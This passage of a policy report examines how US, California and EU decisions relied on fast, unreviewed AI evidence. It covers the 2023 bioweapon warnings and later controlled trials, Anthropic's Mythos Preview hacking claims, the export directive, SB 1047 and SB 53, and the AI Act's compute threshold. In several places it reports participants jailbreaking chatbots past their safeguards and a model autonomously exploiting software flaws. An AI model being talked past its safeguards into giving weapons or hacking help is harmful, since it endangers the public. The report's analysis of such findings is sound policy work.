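Opening the references is the quickest check and should come first. In ten minutes, an official can check that the five or six references behind the claim they want to use exist and support the sentences that cite them. This check would probably have exposed the ENISA and White House errors, and it would have raised questions about the ransomware paper, whose source for Akira was a forecast.

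The next fifteen minutes are best spent checking the headline number. The body of a paper should explain what its authors counted and what they divided it by. If the summary makes a stronger claim than that explanation, the explanation is the better one to quote. Checking the ransomware paper meant adding up eight numbers. For a claim about an AI model, it means finding the exact version, the test date and the settings, and treating the result as provisional if any of them is missing.

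The next check is who has seen the data. If a study has a single author, an unnamed company and records that nobody else can inspect, its findings depend entirely on one person's honesty, and officials should say so in any briefing that cites it. These conditions don't prove that anything is wrong, and economists often have to promise companies anonymity. In the same few minutes, officials should check who paid for the work and what the funders sell.

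Searching for a paper's title with words such as "withdrawn", "retracted" or "criticism" takes five minutes, as does checking the preprint's page for later versions. The search is worth repeating on the day the briefing goes out. A clean result only means that nobody has objected in public yet. The search would not have helped the Congressional Research Service in March 2025, when the doubts about the materials paper were still confidential.

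The rest of the hour should go on emailing someone who knows the subject in practice and has no connection with the authors. For the materials paper, that person was a computer scientist who knew the industry, and for the ransomware paper, it was someone who tracked ransomware gangs. The email should ask whether what the paper describes could have happened, more than whether the research is good. The answer may take a day or two, but a short delay does little harm unless a decision is due that afternoon.

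If the official uses the evidence anyway, the briefing should name the paper, link to the version the official read and say whether anyone independent has checked it. Someone also needs to keep a list of where the claim has been used, so that they can send a correction to everyone who relied on it if the paper turns out to be wrong.

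## When has policy moved on fast, unreviewed evidence?

An hour of checking helps less when nobody has done the study that would settle the question, or when one company holds the data. In 2023, US politicians heard that chatbots might soon help people make biological weapons, before any published study had compared people with and without access to one. In 2026, they faced an AI model with unusual hacking skills that few outsiders could examine.

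### Two warnings in the summer of 2023

The biological warning began with a classroom exercise at MIT, which Soice, Rocha and colleagues described in June 2023 in *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* Students without scientific training, in three groups of three or four, spent an hour asking chatbots to help them plan a pandemic. The chatbots named dangerous viruses, pointed to published methods and suggested ways to obtain materials. They seldom refused, and when they did, two of the groups got past the refusal with jailbreaks, prompts that defeat a model's safeguards.

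Soice and colleagues acknowledged that their study was "a qualitative classroom exercise, not a rigorous set of pre-registered experiments". No group worked with a search engine alone, so nobody could tell what the chatbots had added. The students had also heard experts discuss deliberate pandemics, which may have helped them ask the right questions, and none of them tried any laboratory work. As with the ransomware paper, the claims in the abstract were stronger than those in the body. In the abstract, Soice and colleagues predicted that chatbots would make pandemic agents widely accessible as soon as scientists identified them, but in the body they conceded that chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert through the process.

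The preprint recommended outside testing of new models before release, removing the most dangerous publications from training data, and screening all orders for synthetic DNA. Kevin Esvelt, who conceived the exercise, also held a position at the SecureDNA Foundation, which works on such screening, so he had an interest in the last recommendation. According to the preprint, though, the need for screening has been widely recognized since 2006.

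Seven weeks later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a similar warning to a Senate subcommittee. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023) described six months of research with biosecurity experts on whether AI could fill in the difficult steps of making a biological weapon. The models of the day could fill in some of them, "but incompletely and unreliably". Amodei extrapolated that, without safeguards, there was a substantial risk that AI would fill in all the missing pieces within two to three years.

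Amodei gave senators only an outline of the findings and offered them a private briefing. He testified that the officials and research institutes Anthropic had already briefed all found the results "disquieting". Withholding the details made sense because they might help an attacker, but it left everyone else relying on the company's word. Amodei also used the research to argue for compulsory testing of new models, though he admitted that the science of such testing was at a very early stage.

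### How the warnings reached policy documents

The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Threats Like AI-Aided Bioweapons Confound Policymakers* exaggerated the classroom exercise, saying that the students "showed they could design a deadly new pandemic outbreak in an hour". Soice and colleagues had written that chatbots could not reliably get a non-expert that far, "certainly not in the course of an hour".

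Some legislation was under way before Amodei spoke. On 18 July 2023, Senators Edward Markey and Ted Budd announced two bills on AI and public health, one of which would have had the health department assess AI's risk to biosecurity. The Office of Senator Markey's *Sens. Markey, Budd Announce Legislation to Assess Health Security Risks of AI* (2023) refers to "increasing warnings" without identifying their source. Tampa Free Press' *North Carolina, Massachusetts Lawmakers Intro Bill To Address Biological, Chemical Weapons*, a report on a bill from lawmakers of the same two states, does present the exercise as evidence of the danger. ProPublica's *S.2399* (2023) indicates that the 2023 risk-assessment bill was still in committee in May 2024.

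The testimony had a more visible effect. TRT World's *US senators alarmed over bioweapons risk by AI* (2023) reports that senators from both parties voiced concern at the hearing. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the subcommittee, proposed requiring developers of the most advanced models to get a licence. They had held other hearings by then, so Amodei was at most one influence on the proposal. Congress did not pass it.

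British officials treated the same evidence with more care. The UK Government's October 2023 discussion paper, *Frontier AI capabilities and risks*, acknowledged that experts disagreed about the size of the biological risk. It also identified the main gap in the research: studies did not yet control for what people could find with an ordinary web search.

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. It set a lower reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological data, and it started work on a screening system for synthetic DNA. These measures resemble what Soice et al. and Amodei had asked for. But executive orders don't list their sources, and other specialists had asked for the same things, so the resemblance doesn't show that either source influenced the order.

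*Propaganda or Science*, an online critique from 2023, goes through every biological-risk citation in a policy paper that argued for banning powerful open-source models. The best evidence was Anthropic's statements, which rested on data that no outsider could see. The rest relied on a single experiment without a control group. The number of references made the case look much stronger than it was.

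### The first controlled studies

In January 2024, Mouton, Lucas and Guest at RAND, a US research organisation, published the missing comparison. They asked small teams to spend seven weeks planning a fictional biological attack, some with only the internet and others with a chatbot as well. Experts scored how workable the plans were and found no statistically significant difference between the two groups.

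OpenAI published a similar study a few days later. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students who had taken some biology, then randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet with GPT-4. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, biologists scored an average of 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 and students 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant.

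Both studies were too small to rule out that chatbots helped. RAND's teams also used public models, which sometimes refused to answer, and both studies judged written work, although the laboratory work may be harder. Even so, they made it difficult to argue that the chatbots of 2023 had already transformed the threat. In July 2024 a US Commerce Department agency advised against restricting open-weight models for the time being and recommended that the government monitor the risk.

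### Acting on a risk that nobody could rule out

Companies moved before governments did. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards against biological misuse than it had used for any earlier model. It could no longer rule out that the model was dangerous enough to need them, though it had not established that it was. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that one factor in the decision was a set of internal trials in which novices with Claude did notably better at planning how to acquire a biological weapon. The paper describes earlier trials of this kind as extremely small, with perhaps eight to ten participants.

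OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent in July 2025, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

A trial with ten people would be a poor basis for a law, but it can be enough for a company deciding how to release its own product. The company can tighten or loosen its safeguards within days, and if it is too cautious, the main harm is that some legitimate users get refusals. Biologists do get such refusals. In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, Turner (2026) describes using AI models to fact-check a review of biosecurity research. Turner got refusals from nearly all of them and had to finish the checking by hand.

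### Novices in the laboratory

The largest test of the 2023 warnings came 32 months after the classroom preprint. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a trial in which 153 people with very little laboratory experience attempted five practical tasks over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Earlier hands-on studies had ten participants or fewer. The trial randomly assigned people to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with some of the models' safeguards switched off. The staff who assessed the work did not know which group it came from.

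Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group succeeded more often at growing cells, a basic laboratory skill (68.8% against 55.3%), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also combined all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI somewhat reducing the chance of success and with AI more than doubling it.

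The trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues chose its size assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core sequence. So few did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Finer measurements favour AI. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

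The low success rates also surprised specialists. In a survey before the results, experts and skilled forecasters predicted that 27% of the AI group would finish the sequence, about five times the actual share. Anyone who based policy on expert opinion alone in 2025 would have expected a much larger effect than the trial found.

Results from computer-based tests, meanwhile, looked alarming. Zhang and colleagues, from the AI company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, gave novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting around the models' safeguards to obtain sensitive information. The study had only 57 participants, ten of whom did most of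 the written questions, but the effect was too large to be due to sampling chance.

So two studies from the same month, with models of about the same age, support different conclusions. METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), by a researcher on the laboratory trial, discusses this gap. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, but it was unclear whether a novice could turn such answers into working experiments. One explanation is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, which fits that explanation.

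For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND went back to the participants' chat transcripts and notebooks for one of the tasks, which began with choosing materials and a method at a computer. The original analysis had recorded 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right materials. Only 12 of them (21%) finished the task, which made practical skill look like the obstacle. But many had requested both right and wrong materials and then used the wrong ones, and only 29 had used a combination that could work. If the 12 successes came from those 29, the success rate for the practical part was 41%.

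Much of the failure therefore happened before participants reached the steps that required laboratory skill, and the models had often given bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. Their calculation may overstate the practical success rate, because people who chose correctly were probably more able in other ways. The calculation still weakens the most reassuring reading of the trial, that the need for laboratory skill would protect the public however good the models became.

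### How the 2023 warnings look now

The alarm was premature for the chatbots of 2023. The classroom exercise could not show that chatbots added anything to a web search, and the two controlled studies that followed found no clear benefit.

Amodei's forecast is harder to judge. It covered the period two to three years after his testimony, from July 2025 to July 2026. The laboratory trial took place at the start of that period, and its results do not suggest that AI could then supply a novice with all the missing pieces. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the trial as an estimate of the worst case, since models have improved and a determined attacker might use them better than a student volunteer. A similar trial with 2026 models would be needed to settle the forecast. The absence of an attack would not refute it, because the forecast was conditional on a lack of safeguards and the leading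 companies have since added them.

The focus on novices may be too narrow. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest forms of biological misuse need only basic laboratory skills, which many people have. In *Anthropic report*, Gounder (2026) describes five cases that Anthropic made public in September 2026, in which scientists used Claude for research that raised concern. A trial that recruits novices cannot show how much AI would help scientists like these.

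The DNA screening proposal has held up better than the evidence that accompanied it. The Trump administration revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but it also called for screening in its own AI plan that July. Checking who orders dangerous DNA is useful whether or not the buyer had help from a chatbot, so the policy did not depend on the classroom exercise being right.

### Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview

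The second warning came on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public because of its hacking skills. According to the company's account, summarised in CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* (2026), the model, working on its own, had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and had chained several flaws together into more sophisticated attacks. Anthropic gave selected companies access through Project Glasswing, with up to $100 million in credits, so they could repair their software.

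Restricting the model made sense if the claims were true, but it also kept most specialists from testing them. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes an early reaction that the announcement "smells overhyped", partly because outsiders could not evaluate the model and partly because people's role in finding the flaws was unclear. But *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026), from the AI policy think tank IAPS, urged policymakers to treat the model as a national security risk that required urgent action.

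The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models for the British government, was one outside body with access. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks, in a field where models were already improving quickly. The institute could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems, an important limit that the journalist Tom Quinn emphasised.

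Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gathered the public evidence in June. It separated finding software flaws from exploiting flaws already found, two skills that the April announcement had grouped together.

On an index Epoch AI built from about fifteen exploitation tests, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval from three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had reported that the two models were equally good, and Epoch AI traced part of the disagreement to differences between two versions of Mythos Preview. The earlier version was close to GPT-5.5, but the one companies received in April was much stronger.

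The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Reports of serious flaws from 21 large organisations were 142% above their 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing paid for far more searching than usual, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. Curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, is a useful test because its maintainers had already run other AI tools on its code. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw there and raised four false alarms.

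Anthropic's claim was therefore largely right about exploitation but unproven about discovery. Epoch AI still relied on Anthropic for some of its evidence, including several test scores and the finding that Mythos Preview often ran code of its choice on a target system.

### The order of 2 June

On 2 June, nine days before that review appeared, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) explains that the order set up a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before its release. It focuses on hacking and other national security concerns and explicitly does not create a licence.

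The order's signing ceremony was postponed from May, and members of the administration disagreed openly about the order, according to *What the new AI cybersecurity order signals for content licensing* (Duque, 2026). A leaked draft had proposed 90 days of review instead of 30, according to *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The post also criticizes the administration for classifying the details of how the reviews would work. Just Security, a journal on law and national security, notes that the government had little choice but to make the scheme voluntary, because the order named no law that would let it compel anyone to take part.

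It is reasonable to infer that Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview influenced the order, but that influence remains undocumented. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) directly links the two, describing a process that began with the April announcement. The timing and the emphasis on hacking support that account. But it is a think tank's interpretation, not an official statement of reasons, and other models were also improving at hacking.

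### The directive of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two successors, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 was the version for the general public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from both models. Anthropic had no way to check nationality at scale, so it shut them down for everyone (Small Wars Journal, *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules*, 2026, summarizing an article by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein).

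The public learned of the order from Anthropic. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the government had not disclosed the text, which Anthropic said cited unspecified "national security authorities". Without the text, outsiders could not tell what evidence officials had, whether anyone had tested it, or what Anthropic would need to do to satisfy the government.

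Journalists offered two explanations. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* says the decision was "apparently" prompted by a report from Amazon that someone could jailbreak the model. If so, the decision was about whether the new models' safeguards worked. Epoch AI's review, published the day before, addressed how skilled the models were, so even a perfect review of that kind could not have confirmed or refuted the reported reason.

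The other explanation is the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic, which had refused to let it use the company's products for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons. In March the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. Newstex's *Anthropic's Mythos ban exposes AI regulation's fault lines* reports that some observers, including Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, suspected that the directive was motivated by pique. The two explanations could both be true, since officials who already distrusted the company may have taken a jailbreak report more seriously. The directive is unpublished, so the public has no good way to weigh them.

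Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls the legal basis unprecedented because Commerce applied export law to people merely using a model. An essay for the Harvard Law Review considers whether Commerce could instead have listed the models themselves as controlled goods. It probably could not, because in May 2025 the Trump administration had rescinded the rule that would have created the relevant category.

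The directive made the voluntary framework less optional for other companies. OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a small number of government-vetted organisations (Stratfor, *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing*, 2026). Anthropic's two models returned on 1 July, after 19 days. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, argued in October 2026 that the result was a licensing system in practice. According to the Center for American Progress, the administration reportedly finished the details of the framework in early August but did not publish them. The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing to release information about them.

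### Speed, data and reversal

The table lists each decision with the evidence or event that came before it. In most rows, we can be certain of the order, but not that the earlier evidence or event influenced the decision.

| Decision | Time since the earlier evidence or event | Who held the data | What happened to the decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Senate bills on AI and health security, July 2023 | Six weeks after the classroom preprint | Soice and colleagues, who published a summary but kept no detailed records | The risk-assessment bill was still in committee ten months later |
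| Biden's executive order, October 2023 | 14 weeks after Amodei's testimony | Anthropic, with private briefings for officials | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| Stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Applied at release, after internal trials | Anthropic, which published a summary | Anthropic can change them at will |
| Trump's executive order, June 2026 | Eight weeks after the Mythos Preview announcement | Anthropic, its partners and the UK institute | Still in force, with its details secret |
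| Export directive, June 2026 | Three days after the release of the models | The government and, reportedly, Amazon | Access returned after 19 days |

Decisions came at similar speeds in 2023 and 2026, apart from the directive, but the time needed to check the claims differed much more. Controlled evidence on biology appeared seven months after the classroom preprint, and a large laboratory trial took more than two and a half years, because researchers had to recruit people and watch them work. For Mythos Preview, a government institute and then Epoch AI had useful answers within about two months. Computers can score most hacking tests, so the main obstacle was access to the model. A government can often check a hacking claim before it decides, if the developer lets someone test the model.

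Private data caused different problems in the two cases. In 2023, senators had to decide how far to trust evidence that Anthropic held, though any of them could ask for a briefing. In June 2026, the government kept its reasons private, so Anthropic's customers and competitors had to guess at them. OpenAI could not look up the standard that Anthropic had failed to meet, which may help explain why OpenAI accepted a restricted release of its own.

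All of these decisions were reversible on paper, but some had effects that were much harder to undo than others. A risk assessment that turns out to be unnecessary wastes some staff time. The directive cut off users around the world with no warning, and lifting it did not make up for the 19 days without access or restore their confidence that the models would stay available. Anthropic's decision in April to start with a small group of companies was easier to revise, because the company could widen access as the evidence improved. A full public release would have been harder to undo, because withdrawing a model would not fix the flaws that attackers had already found with it.

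## What happened when governments took longer?

California and the European Union both took longer to pass their main AI laws. California's governor vetoed a bill in 2024, asking for better evidence, and signed a different one exactly a year later. The EU negotiated its AI Act for more than three years. In that time, ChatGPT was released, and the rules for general-purpose models became the most disputed part of the law.

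### The veto of SB 1047

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophes such as an AI-assisted biological attack. According to Bustamante, the California Senate first passed it 32–1. Wiener weakened it in August on advice from industry, and it then passed the Assembly 48–16 and the Senate 30–9. Brice (2024), in *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, describes an intense lobbying campaign over the bill, which would in effect have set a national standard.

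Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe, but refused to accept a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". His most specific objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. Senator Scott Wiener's office rejected any suggestion that the bill was not based on evidence, saying that leading AI experts had helped to write it.

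Newsom announced on the same day that outside experts would help the state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The group was led by the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Tour Chayes and by Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* noted that Li had criticised the bill. Yoshua Bengio, who had supported it, was among the 24 outside reviewers of the group's draft.

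### What the experts produced

The group published a draft on 18 March 2025, received more than 60 comments and issued the final version on 17 June, 261 days after the veto. The California Governor's Office (2025) described the group's task as "an empirical, science-based trajectory analysis" of frontier models and their risks.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* contains no new analysis of that kind. For current capabilities and risks, the group relied mainly on the first International AI Safety Report, whose experts disagreed about whether progress would be slow, rapid or extremely rapid. The group argued that AI lacks a rigorous science of testing, so policymakers should use a broad range of evidence, including simulations and historical comparisons. It examined how tobacco and oil companies had handled their own research on harm, and how early design choices had shaped the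 internet. It mainly recommended rules that would produce better evidence, through disclosure, outside evaluation and reports of harm, and it took no position on any particular bill.

The nine-month expert review relied on company documents only a few weeks old for evidence of what the newest models could do. Six of the report's 145 references are system cards or model cards. Between the draft and the final version, the group added paragraphs on new signs of risk, citing OpenAI's April card for o3 and Anthropic's May card for Claude Opus 4.

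AI changed a lot in the year between the veto and the new law. Reasoning models, which OpenAI had just introduced when Newsom vetoed SB 1047, became standard. DeepSeek released R1, and Anthropic applied stricter biological safeguards to Claude Opus 4. METR's time horizon estimates rose from about 20 minutes for OpenAI's o1-preview (September 2024) to more than two hours for GPT-5 (August 2025). An analysis finished soon after the veto would have been out of date before the governor could sign a bill based on it.

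### The two bills compared

Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, before the draft report came out. An early version contained SB 1047's protections for whistleblowers and its plan for a public computing cluster. The Senate passed it 37–0 in May. In July, after the final report, Wiener added the rules on safety plans, disclosure and incidents. The Assembly approved the bill on 12 September, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models*, and Newsom signed it on 29 September.

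The comparison below uses the full texts in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* and GovBuddy's *SB 53*. The last column is a judgement based partly on an official analysis of the late amendments.

| Provision | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 | Likely reason for the change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ training operations, costing over $100 million | More than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million | Politics |
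| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban | The report and politics |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to turn off models they control | No requirement | The report and politics |
| Safety plan | Detailed duties, with a redacted plan published | The company publishes its own approach and must follow it | The report and politics |
| Risk assessments | Test results kept on file; a yearly statement to the attorney general | Summary published by the day of release | The report |
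| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None; the company says how far outsiders took part | Politics |
| Incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Politics, for the narrower definition of an incident |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, and contractors and advisers who work on risk | Employees who work on risk | Politics |
| Changing the threshold | A state agency issues new rules each year, with a new board's approval | A state department advises; the legislature decides | The report for the criteria, politics for the weaker power |
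| Companies that rent out computing power | Must check customers who could train a covered model | No requirement | Unclear |
| Largest fine | 10% of the model's computing cost, 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation | Politics |
| Public computing cluster | Planned | Planned | No change |

The fines are not exactly equivalent because SB 1047's percentages applied to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. For a newly trained model that cost $100 million, the maximum fine would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one.

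### What the report changed, and what lobbying changed

The report's influence is clearest in the rules for updating SB 53. The group had advised lawmakers to consider three things when choosing a threshold: how early a developer can know that it applies, how easy it is to measure, and whether outsiders can verify the result. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to consider all three when it recommends changes. Its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027.

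The report also helps explain the move from controlling releases to requiring disclosure. A law that bans models posing an "unreasonable" risk needs reliable ways to measure that risk, and the group had found the science of testing immature. But the group did not reject the ban, and companies had their own reasons to want it dropped. In a letter supporting SB 53, Anthropic welcomed disclosure rules in place of the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates".

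Most of the remaining cuts were made for political reasons. *SB 53 (Wiener)*, an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection dated 11 September 2025, lists amendments made "to address opposition concerns". The amendments removed the independent audits, which would have started in 2030, dropped contractors from the whistleblower protections and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. They also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

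Two of these changes went against the report. The group had called outside evaluation essential, and the committee acknowledged in its analysis that the audits were in line with that emphasis. Several findings at the start of SB 53 repeat the report's principles almost word for word, but one drops third-party evaluations from the report's list of key ways to increase transparency, keeping only whistleblower protections and public information sharing.

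The group had also advised against thresholds based on a company's size, because small companies such as DeepSeek can build influential models. Trade associations quoted this advice when they objected to the revenue threshold, but the threshold stayed in the law. Newsom signed SB 53 even though it focuses on the largest models, which had been his most specific criticism of SB 1047, and limits most duties further to the largest companies. In the law's findings, the legislature concedes that smaller developers may pose a catastrophic risk in future and that the state may then need another law.

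The extra year also did not remove weak evidence from the discussion. The committee's paragraph on biological weapons relies on the MIT classroom exercise of 2023. It does not mention the RAND and OpenAI studies, which had found no clear benefit from chatbots and had been public for 20 months. The committee may reasonably have judged that 2024 results no longer applied to 2025 models, but the same objection applies even more strongly to an exercise from 2023.

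### A European law that started before ChatGPT

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The proposal regulated AI by use. It banned a few practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and set strict requirements for "high-risk" uses, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. This approach works poorly for a model that can do any of these things, because its developer may not know how a customer will use it.

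Governments had begun to discuss this gap before ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022. Six days later, the member states agreed a joint position that would have extended some high-risk requirements to general-purpose AI, leaving the details for later. The European Parliament went further in June 2023 and proposed separate duties for developers of general-purpose models. That November, France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead of binding rules, partly to protect European developers. Negotiators reached a compromise on 8 December 2023, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

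Under the compromise, every developer of a general-purpose model has to document it, with some exemptions for open models. Developers whose models pose "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce that risk, secure the model and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

### Where 10²⁵ came from

There was fairly good evidence for setting some threshold based on computing power, but much weaker evidence for setting it at 10²⁵. Models trained with more computing power had, on average, been more capable, and a developer can estimate the amount before training starts. The Commission said the 10²⁵ threshold would capture the most advanced models of the time, GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. OpenAI had not disclosed how much computing power GPT-4 took, so even its inclusion relied on outside estimates. No study had shown that serious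 danger begins at 10²⁵, and President Biden's executive order, signed less than six weeks before the compromise, used a general threshold ten times as high.

A common approximation shows how the threshold works in practice:

training operations ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters the model uses to process each token (a piece of text), and D is the number of tokens in its training data. Meta's Llama 3.1, from July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, almost four times the threshold. The base model for DeepSeek's R1 uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, about a third of the threshold.

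The extra training that turned the base model into R1 cost about 5% as much as the base model, so it probably added little to this total. The Act presumes that Llama 3.1 poses systemic risk but makes no such presumption about R1, which was far better at mathematics. Both models fall below California's threshold of 10²⁶.

The threshold has also become less selective. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above it by mid-2025. It probably still covers the most capable models from the largest developers, though few of these developers publish the figures that would confirm this, but it now covers many ordinary models too. It also leaves out the computing power a model uses while answering, which gives reasoning models much of their ability. The California group concluded that such thresholds work best, if at all, as a simple first filter to decide which models deserve a closer look.

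The Act allows for corrections. The Commission can change the threshold or add other measures, unless the Parliament or the member states object within three months, a period they can extend by another three. It can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. In doing so, it considers factors such as test results and the number of business users. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model poses no systemic risk. California has less flexibility because the legislature must pass another law to change its definitions.

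### The timetable up to December 2026

The Act takes effect in stages, and the EU has postponed some of them. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk requirements, mainly because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late. In May 2026, less than three months before the original deadline, negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on new dates.

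| Part of the Act | Original date | Date after the May 2026 agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Banned practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| General-purpose models released before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |
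| AI in products that already have safety rules, such as machinery | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

As of December 2026, the rules that negotiators added last are in force, but most of the requirements at the centre of the 2021 proposal for the EU's AI Act are not. If the new dates hold, employers and banks will first have to meet those requirements more than six and a half years after the proposal. The delay arose because standards bodies needed longer than the Act allowed to turn its general duties into technical instructions. A lack of evidence does not explain it, since evidence that hiring software could discriminate was already public in 2021.

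### What the extra time bought, and what it cost

For the EU, the clearest gain was an Act that covers general-purpose models. The 2021 text would have needed a major amendment soon after ChatGPT appeared, which is fairly certain because that text is public. An Act passed in 2022 might still have covered these models, since the member states were already working on them. A quick law with a good amendment procedure might also have covered them sooner. The threshold was set in the final months of bargaining, so the earlier years of negotiation did little to test it.

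After another year, California had a better-drafted disclosure rule. SB 1047 would have let developers keep their test results on file, whereas SB 53 makes large developers publish a summary of their risk assessments by the day they release a model. Google's late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro shows why that deadline matters, although SB 53 might not have covered the release. Google has not said whether training the model took more than 10²⁶ operations, the law's threshold, and a company might claim that an "experimental" version falls under the exemption for releases made primarily for evaluation. The texts of the bills can't show whether the new rule has made any model safer.

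SB 53 also won more support in the Assembly, where it received 59 votes, compared with 48 for SB 1047. In the Senate, LegiScan's *CA SB53* records a final vote of 29–8, almost the same as the 30–9 for the earlier bill. More importantly, Governor Newsom signed SB 53 and Anthropic endorsed it. New York's governor signed a similar law that December. It is impossible to say how much of this support came from the report, because SB 53 was also much weaker than SB 1047.

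California went through 2025 without binding rules on catastrophic risk. During that year, it mainly lacked the published safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection that SB 1047 would have provided. The bill's audits and penalties for harm would have started only in January 2026, when SB 53 took effect. Nobody knows whether the missing measures would have prevented any harm. No AI disaster on the scale that either bill describes is known to have happened in 2025, but one year without a disaster is little evidence about the risk of a rare event.

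The loss of the audits may last much longer than a year. The experts had recommended more outside evaluation, so the loss shouldn't be blamed on waiting for evidence. But the extra year gave opponents another round of negotiation, which they used to get the audits removed.

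## Should policymakers act before the evidence has been vetted?

Governments beyond California and the EU also have to choose between acting on thin evidence about AI and waiting for more. Researchers disagree about whether it is worse to act too early or too late, and about what other options governments have.

### Two versions of the dilemma

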